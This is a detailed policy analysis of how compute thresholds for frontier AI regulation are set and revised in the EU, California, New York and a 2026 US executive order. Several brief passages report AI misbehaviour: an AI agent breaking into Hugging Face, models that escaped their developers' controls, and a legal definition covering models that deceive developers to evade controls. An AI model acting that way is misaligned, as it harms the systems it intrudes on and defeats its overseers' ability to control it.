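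Companies also had leverage that other participants lacked, because the Code needed their signatures. One civil society representative told the investigators that without those signatures the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". The process continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out, but if Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had all refused to sign, the Commission would have had to start again with common rules or check each company separately. The Commission's power to write those rules limited this leverage, but it had also promised to make the Act easier to comply with. Virkkunen said in February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

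### Who signed

Eight days after the Code's publication, Meta refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and that some measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. The refusal matters because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the earlier calculations, is above the EU's threshold. Meta still has the same legal duties but must show the AI Office by other means that it meets them.

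The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It does not list Apple, which was on the reported list for the provider workshops, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed with reservations. The Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the Code was adequate.

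Most of the leading Western developers accepted the safety chapter, and the exception had opposed the Code from early on. Supporters can take this as a sign that the consultation produced workable rules. Critics can answer that companies signed because they had already softened the text. The record partly supports both views. The companies accepted outside evaluators they had not wanted, but the final text left out the fixed reports and mandatory discrimination check they disliked.

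### The Code since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Just before that date, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission's leaders in a letter to use these powers "with confidence and resolve". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with the companies. The companies that signed the Code already had a standing forum for this, a Taskforce chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

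The Commission took its first formal step on 29 August, issuing two sets of binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The AI Office's first questions therefore covered outside evaluation, which companies had resisted during the drafting. A signatory that had followed the Code would already have most of the answers in its Model Reports.

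The public sees much less than the AI Office. Companies have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. People outside the companies can still report suspected violations. The Commission has opened a complaints tool, a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on the models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

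Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how well incident reporting works. Under the Code, a signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the Code, and an intrusion of this kind appears to fall under the five-day limit. Benifei may have been right that no report arrived first, but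 these reports go to the AI Office in confidence, so a member of Parliament would not necessarily know.

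## Who can change the EU's thresholds now?

The AI Act sets the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission can change it without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed one, although France, Germany and a study written for the Commission had favored a higher figure. The Commission has set several other compute figures through guidelines, which neither Parliament nor the Council can veto.

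### The steps of a delegated act

Under Article 51(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the Commission must adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission judges when a change is necessary, and it has no deadline. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that might call for a change. The Commission may raise or lower the threshold, and it may add benchmarks, such as scores on standard tests.

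Under Article 97, the Commission drafts the act and consults experts chosen by each member state, who advise but do not vote. The Commission normally puts the draft online for four weeks so that anyone can comment, but Article 97 does not require this. After adopting the act, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, and they have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission they will not object.

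If neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected, an act adopted on 1 March would take effect in early June, or in early September if either asked for more time. The 10^25 threshold would apply until then.

Blocking an act is difficult. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), so abstentions and absences help the Commission. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany would therefore need at least 18 other member states to block an act. Neither institution can amend an act, so members of Parliament who preferred a threshold of 3 × 10^25 to a proposed 10^26 could only accept 10^26 or keep the current 10^25.

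Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time under Article 97, although this would not undo an act already in force. Otherwise the power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically, unless either institution opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends.

These safeguards all protect against a change that Parliament or the Council dislikes, but they do little for someone who thinks the Commission should have acted and hasn't. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but the law in that case set a deadline. Article 51(3) sets none, so a similar lawsuit over the compute threshold would probably be hard to win.

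### Compute figures without a veto

The Commission used a different instrument for questions that the Act leaves open. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which accept compute estimates accurate to within 30%, also set a compute figure for what counts as a general-purpose model. Developers of such models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, even if the models are far below 10^25.

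The Act defines these models as ones that show "significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks well. Its preamble adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify, but it does not specify how much data. The Commission turned this into a compute figure because developers can easily estimate compute and because it reflects both model size and the amount of data.

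The EU AI Office first published a draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), and invited comments from 22 April to 22 May 2025. BIS also gave the American public 30 days to comment. Anyone with relevant expertise could fill in the EU's online survey, a less strict requirement than for the Code of Practice. National officials on the AI Board had heard about the planned guidelines some weeks earlier, according to the European Commission's minutes of a spring meeting.

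| | Draft, April 2025 | Final version, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Above 10^22 FLOP, and able to generate text or images | Above 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video |
| Another company modifies a general-purpose model and takes on duties for it | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above one-third of the original model's training compute |
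| Another company modifies a systemic-risk model and takes on the extra duties | Above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Above one-third of the original model's training compute |
| A developer modifies its own model | May become a separate model, above the same figures | Remains the same model |

The first figure rose tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^23. By the earlier rule of thumb (six times parameters times tokens), a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion, which is roughly as much text as Meta used for its far larger Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission had thus greatly raised the amount of data it considered large. At the rental price assumed earlier, the chip time costs about $12,500 for the smaller run and about $125,000 for the larger one.

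The change was even greater for companies that adapt other people's models. Suppose a small firm refines the Llama model, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Under the draft, the firm would have taken on a general-purpose developer's duties, limited to its own changes, after spending about $4,000 on chips, and the extra systemic-risk duties at about $4 million. Under the final version, it has neither set of duties until it uses about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs around $17 million. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines otherwise assess case by case whether a modification is significant.

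The one-third rule also adjusts automatically, because the threshold for modifiers rises with the compute used to train the original model. The Commission did not make the 10^25 threshold adjust this way, and could not have done so in guidelines. However, the one-third rule can be hard to apply, because developers often keep their training compute secret and a modifier may not know what one-third of it is. In that case, the modifier uses one-third of the relevant fixed threshold.

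### Did the consultation move the numbers?

The numbers changed after the consultation, and the Commission explained one of the changes in a footnote. The draft's reference examples had included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. Academic groups and research nonprofits had trained these purely for research, so the Commission decided that they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. No EU official published even a short explanation of the tenfold cut of 2023.

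The footnote does not credit any respondent, however. Between the two versions, the Commission also took advice from a pool of experts assembled by its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. On 30 June it presented a version to the member states on the AI Board. The Commission does not appear to have published a summary of the survey responses. Respondents may well have pointed out that the draft would cover university models, since this was clear from the examples, but the public record does not show whether they did.

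Some critics wanted a different kind of measure. During the consultation, Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said in the firm's *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* (2025) that the draft understated the problem when it called compute an "imperfect proxy". He doubted that the Commission could audit the compute a developer reported, and asked what would happen once AI models were trained on quantum computers. The final guidelines keep compute as "the most suitable approach at present" and add that the Commission may take benchmarks into account in the future. This addresses the general objection to compute but not the one about auditing.

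The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company above 10^23 can also argue that its model does only one thing, such as transcribing speech or predicting the weather. The figure still matters a great deal because the Commission has committed to base its enforcement on the guidelines and can now impose fines. People without a lobbyist had a better chance to comment on this figure than on 10^25 in 2023, but no elected body could reject it.

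### The stalled revision of 10^25

Doubts about the systemic-risk threshold were common well before the duties applied. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported in February 2025 that newer training methods were undermining it. The study by Erben and colleagues gave the Commission a specific alternative by recommending 10^26.

By the summer the Commission seemed to be preparing to change the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex on 30 July that the Commission would brief member states on its plan at the AI Board meeting of 18 September. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who had just helped write the Code's safety chapter, also supported a revision and a mechanism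 for rebutting the classification. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in early September, in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, that the Commission had moved the meeting to 24 October because of delays to other work on the Act. ERTICO's summary of the October meeting, *AI strategy and implementation of the AI Act*, lists preparations for the simplification law, a help desk for companies and a code on labeling AI-generated content among the Commission's immediate priorities, but not the threshold.

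In February 2026, a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by MLex and described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note listed work on systemic-risk criteria as a lower priority. A review need not lead to a new threshold, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though experts and governments had urged one.

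Lawmakers then amended the AI Act without changing the threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that it left the duties for general-purpose models in place. In the consolidated text, Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25, with no amendment marked. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which describes the board's 18 November meeting, does not list the threshold among its topics either.

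The Commission has not publicly explained the delay. Timing may be part of the reason, since companies were preparing for enforcement from August 2026 and a new figure would have changed who had to prepare. Bertuzzi described the issue as adapting the rules to the market while keeping them predictable. Raising the threshold may also have become politically harder. France and Germany wanted a higher one to help their own developers, but that became awkward to defend in a year when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

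The Commission's own guidelines support the legal case for raising the threshold. The Act's test is whether a model's abilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission interprets this as a standard that rises as models improve. A threshold that now covers dozens of models no longer picks out the most advanced. Better algorithms, which Article 51(3) mentions, would justify lowering the threshold only if the Act were aimed at a fixed level of ability, and the Commission has expressly rejected that reading.

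Supporters of keeping the 10^25 threshold can reply that if a model just above it can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the release of more dangerous models does not make it any safer. Under this view, the problem is the definition in the Act, which the Commission cannot amend by delegated act.

### How many models exceed it

Nobody outside the Commission and the companies has an exact count. The firmest public figure in this account is Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a secondhand report from Tech Jacks Solutions, puts Epoch's May 2026 count at more than 30, more than double an earlier number. The two counts are hard to reconcile unless Epoch counted differently, since a model that has passed 10^25 stays above it. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The total is therefore probably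 well above 33 by now, but the evidence supports only a rough estimate of "several dozen".

Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. A complete list would let the public see how many companies a higher threshold would exempt. But the Commission would still rely on what developers told it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify how much compute a developer had used.

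### Exemptions and the scientific panel

The Commission can also exempt individual models from the threshold by accepting a developer's argument that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The developer cannot rely on its safety measures, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk. If the Commission intends to refuse, it must first send a draft decision so that the developer can respond.

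When it judges these cases, the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The developer of a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a much better argument in late 2026 than it would have had in 2023. If the Commission regularly accepted such arguments, it would in effect raise the threshold without a delegated act for Parliament or the Council to object to. The guidelines also give outsiders no part in the procedure, so a campaign group that thought a model dangerous could not answer the developer's case.

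The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, the panel's members serve two-year terms and advise on the classification of models, among other things. The Commission appointed them in June 2026, less than two months before enforcement began.

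Some of the panel's members helped shape the earlier texts. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists Bengio, who supported revising the threshold, Matthias Samwald, another author of the Code's safety chapter, and Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 paper that used 10^26 as an example. Members sit as individuals, and no more than three may be citizens of the same country. Few groups would be better informed about which abilities a model has. But the members were chosen for their expertise and do not represent the companies that bear the costs or the people who bear the risks.

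So far the panel has worked on incidents, not the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their controls. On 23 November 2026 they discussed their first areas of work, including evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Members may propose further topics, so the panel could still take up the 10^25 threshold and advise the Commission to change it, but it could not change the threshold itself.

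Groups with something at stake sit on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, whose members come from academia, civil society and industry. Uuk reports that in November the forum elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial. Its breakout groups discussed AI companions and agents as possible subjects for advice.

### Speed against debate

The usual argument for delegated acts is that a legislature cannot keep up with the technology. Parliament, the Council and the Commission took three years over the AI Act, and many experts thought its compute threshold was already out of date by the time the duties applied. A delegated act takes only a few months once the Commission has a draft, and officials can consult specialists throughout.

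The record since 2024 weakens this argument. The Commission has held the power for more than two years without using it. The Digital Omnibus, an ordinary law, went from proposal in November 2025 to signature on 8 July 2026, a little under eight months. A delegated act could take seven months after drafting, with four weeks of feedback and a full objection period. Lawmakers were hurrying to beat an August deadline, and an ordinary law would usually take longer. But the threshold has not changed because the Commission has not decided to change it, and a quicker procedure would not have helped with that.

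Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues more broadly that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a flexible category. In his view, this preserves scientific uncertainty instead of resolving it and leaves private companies to make key decisions about what the category covers. The compute threshold is the one part of the category that a company cannot easily interpret to its own advantage, which is a reason to debate its revision in public and to be cautious about softening it through individual exemptions.

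Parliament would not necessarily debate a change made by delegated act less than it debated the original threshold. In March 2024, members could in practice only accept or reject 10^25 along with the rest of the AI Act. A delegated act that only replaced 10^25 with 10^26 would let them vote on the figure separately. A group of members could table an objection, argue for the lower figure and force a recorded vote. They would need 361 votes to win. But neither Parliament nor the Council can begin the procedure, so members cannot vote on a change until the Commission adopts an act.

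## Did state legislatures give the public more of a say?

Any member of a US state legislature can write a compute threshold into a bill without waiting for an executive body to propose one, and the other members can amend the bill and vote on it. Legislators in California and New York did this between 2024 and 2026. They kept the federal figure of 10^26 operations throughout, but argued about which companies above it should have duties, what those duties should be, and who could change the figure later.

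### California's first bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023, a few weeks before the executive order, hoping for comments. He received few until spring 2024, when the full bill, SB 1047, was before the Legislature. By June it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

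The cost test would have excluded almost nothing at first, since 10^26 operations cost about $125 million at the rental price used earlier. It would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. If the price halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $62 million, and the bill would cover only models trained with more than about 1.6 × 10^26. The effective threshold would have risen even if regulators left the compute figure alone.

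A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire outside auditors. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as helping to make a mass-casualty weapon. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a new state body would have updated the compute figures every year from 2027. That body would have answered to a five-member board with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. Only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

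The committee heard the bill on 18 June 2024. Each side had two witnesses, who got two minutes each. Other people in the room could give only their name, organization and position, though anyone could send written testimony. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, and Ari Kagan, who had founded an AI start-up, spoke for the bill. A scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company and Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce spoke against it.

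Daylami called the thresholds arbitrary and objected to letting a state body change them, but did not suggest other figures. The scientist admitted that the bill would not cover the company's model, but could imagine spending $100 million on training one day.

The hearing produced an estimate of the cost of safety testing, which the federal consultation never got. When a member asked what testing involved, Chris Painter of METR, which took no position on the bill, said it took a matter of weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. That is a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. The trade associations that later wrote to BIS gave no such estimate, and no one was able to ask them for one.

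However, the committee had just rewritten much of the bill, and Daylami was still reading the changes. Joe Patterson, the vice chair, complained that he had not had time to hear from the people affected, and the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, apologized for the timetable.

Much of the debate over the bill took place elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". In August, Wiener accepted amendments that set a $10 million minimum cost for refined models and limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. The Senate gave the bill final approval by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

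### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether to regulate models by the cost and computation behind them or by their actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too broad, since it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model and ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

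These objections call for different remedies. If small models are dangerous, the state should lower the threshold or test what models can do. If where a model is used matters most, the state should regulate uses, as the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act did. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether or not a bank or hospital uses it, so a rule based on settings would miss the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Newsom did not propose another threshold, but he accepted that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence.

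### Three experts, a draft and sixty replies

Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts to advise on regulation: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and a final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June. The final version lists 24 reviewers of the draft, most of them academics. Two of the reviewers, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, were also helping to write the EU's Code of Practice at the time.

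Anyone could comment on the draft through an online form, and the group received more than 60 submissions. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. Many commenters wanted thresholds that could change over time. Some called a compute threshold useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to reject the idea more firmly, but both sides acknowledged that it had serious flaws.

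The group published a summary of these arguments and a list of what it had changed. It strengthened its criticism of relying on training compute alone, put more emphasis on updating, and added a discussion of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. BIS published nothing comparable, and neither did the European Commission after consulting on its guidelines. The group did not name the commenters or answer them one by one, but readers can see that the changes were in line with the comments.

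The Governor of California (2025) described this as "robust public participation". The description fits organizations and specialists better than ordinary residents, whose views appear mainly in a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that the report cites. In the survey, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The report cites no findings from the survey about thresholds.

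The final report recommends no specific threshold. It advises using compute, if at all, as a first filter and allowing both the threshold and the measure itself to be replaced. It warns against general tests based on a developer's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models, but says a revenue test may suit a law meant to shield start-ups.

### SB 53 and the $500 million test

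Wiener put parts of the report into a new bill, SB 53. In early September 2025, after talks with the governor's staff and others, he narrowed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported that, "to address opposition concerns", he had raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million, dropped outside audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered.

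The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed a year to the day after vetoing its predecessor, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used to refine it later. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

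Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The first has revenue of $400 million. It must publish basic facts at release, such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report serious incidents and may not punish safety staff who raise concerns. The second has revenue of $600 million. It must do all this and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments for each new model. The penalty for missing documents and reports applies only to large developers such as the second company, so the first company's duties to publish and report are hard to enforce.

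The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations cited the working group's warning about company size to argue against the revenue test. They wrote that small developers could also build dangerous models, and gave DeepSeek as the example. Their reading of the report was fair, but dropping the revenue test would not have covered DeepSeek, because its models at the time had used far fewer than 10^26 operations. At the hearing, Wiener answered the general point by saying that start-ups should not have the same obligations as Google or Meta.

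### Incident reports and quarterly summaries

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

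The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not count unless the model had also deceived its developer in this way, whereas the EU's Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches in their own right.

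Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses and reports to the office. Wiener's earlier version would have made such assessments public. They are now confidential, and the state's public-records law does not apply to them or to the incident reports. The office will publish yearly anonymized reports on incidents starting in January 2027, so Californians cannot yet judge how well the system works.

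The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including the figure. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this, two questions the working group had raised. It must also take account of stakeholders, "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". Consumer groups and unions are not on that list, though the wording doesn't exclude them.

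Only the Legislature can act on the advice. That gives elected members more control than under SB 1047, where an agency could have changed the compute figure by itself. The 10^26 threshold will also stay in place, covering more models each year, unless both houses pass a new bill.

### New York signs one law and keeps another

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed both houses in 2025. Its threshold, like SB 1047's, combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in computing costs. It required incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Unlike SB 53, it had no procedure for reviewing its definitions.

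Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to change it. New York calls such changes chapter amendments. The governor signs the bill as passed, and the legislature later passes the agreed changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's memo, which made her signature conditional on this agreement. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers introduced the amending bill the day before the 2026 session began. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

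| | Trigger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as passed and signed (2025) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | $10 million, then $30 million |
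| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | $1 million, then $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the penalties in New York. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules under it.

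Legislators voted on the new trigger, but the governor and legislative leaders had settled it before the amending bill existed. Defenders of the cost test had to persuade members to break an agreement that the governor had already relied on. The public can compare the two texts, as with the EU drafts of 2023, but cannot see who asked for which change.

### What the hearings added

Wiener told the committee in September 2025 that 10^26 was consistent with SB 1047, and nobody at the hearing asked where the figure had come from. It had passed from the executive order to SB 1047 and then to SB 53, and New York used it too. In four opportunities to debate the figure, the only complaint was that thresholds were arbitrary. The committee's staff wrongly described SB 1047's figure as operations per second.

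The hearings affected the bill's other provisions more than its compute threshold. Wiener publicly changed the revenue test, the audits, the penalties and the power to revise, and members could read the reasons in the committee's analysis. Members of the European Parliament had nothing comparable when they voted on the AI Act. However, the analysis does not link each change to the opponent who obtained it, and the talks with the governor's staff were private.

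More kinds of people took part than in the federal consultation. The committee listed more than 50 supporters of SB 53, including unions, parents' groups, iron workers and Anthropic, and nine business groups that opposed it or wanted changes. Few of them got to speak. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records two main witnesses for the bill, from Encode and Economic Security California Action. The Economic Security California Action witness used the allotted two minutes to discuss a public computing cluster that the bill also created. Daylami, again the leading opponent, mostly referred members to a letter. Committee member Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them.

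The committee approved the bill 12 to 1, six days after the date of the final amendments, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 two days later. The public therefore had less than a week to object to the $500 million test before the committee voted, whereas BIS had allowed 30 days for comment. Californians can look up how their state senator voted, which nobody could do with the executive order.

### One state's voters and a national industry

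SB 53 applies to companies that do business in California, wherever they train their models, and every leading American developer does business there. Ohio residents who use the same models cannot vote for California's legislators. Developers could also face 50 different sets of rules, and even Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state laws.

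Wiener agreed that one federal law would be ideal, but noted that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law. The Ohio resident had no vote on the federal figure of 10^26 either. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and does not let California block a model's release, so people in other states can read the published frameworks without losing access to anything. The reply is weaker on cost, because developers can't realistically leave a market of California's size and may pass some of the expense on to customers who had no say in the law.

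State rules have so far varied less than critics of a patchwork feared, because New York copied the trigger in California's SB 53. SB 53 also leaves room for a national rule. It yields to any federal law that overrides it, as several proposals in Congress would, and the Office of Emergency Services may accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of its own. California has also barred its cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which gives the industry the uniformity within the state that it wants from Congress nationally.

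## Who decides which models are covered under the 2026 US order?

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the military's secret networks. The tests behind the director's decision are classified, and the order doesn't mention training compute. The federal government no longer has a public compute threshold, but California and New York have one in their statutes. They took their figure of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 order.

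### A threshold for cyber skill

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things. The first was a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model is covered. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, which for cyber capabilities might be finding flaws in a program or breaking into a simulated company network.

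The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting other military officials, the National Cyber Director (the White House's cybersecurity chief), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Outsiders have no part in this decision, though officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer may "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether its model is covered, but the order doesn't specify who applies the threshold to a particular model or who answers the developer.

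In 2023 nobody outside government could comment on the threshold either, but developers could predict whether it covered them. The company in the earlier example could work out before renting any chips that it would not have to report. Under the 2026 order, it would have to train all or much of the model and then ask whether it was covered.

The new test addresses an old complaint about compute thresholds. In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation asked BIS to judge models by performance, and Governor Newsom vetoed California's first bill partly because it judged them by cost and computation. A small model that was very good at breaking into networks would escape a threshold of 10^26 but not a test of cyber skill. However, the order's benchmark measures only cyber skill, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The 2023 order listed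 both dangers.

### How voluntary is the review?

The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners would get the model before the public, who might wait much longer because the order doesn't limit how long a developer can restrict a model to its partners.

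Section 3 also includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

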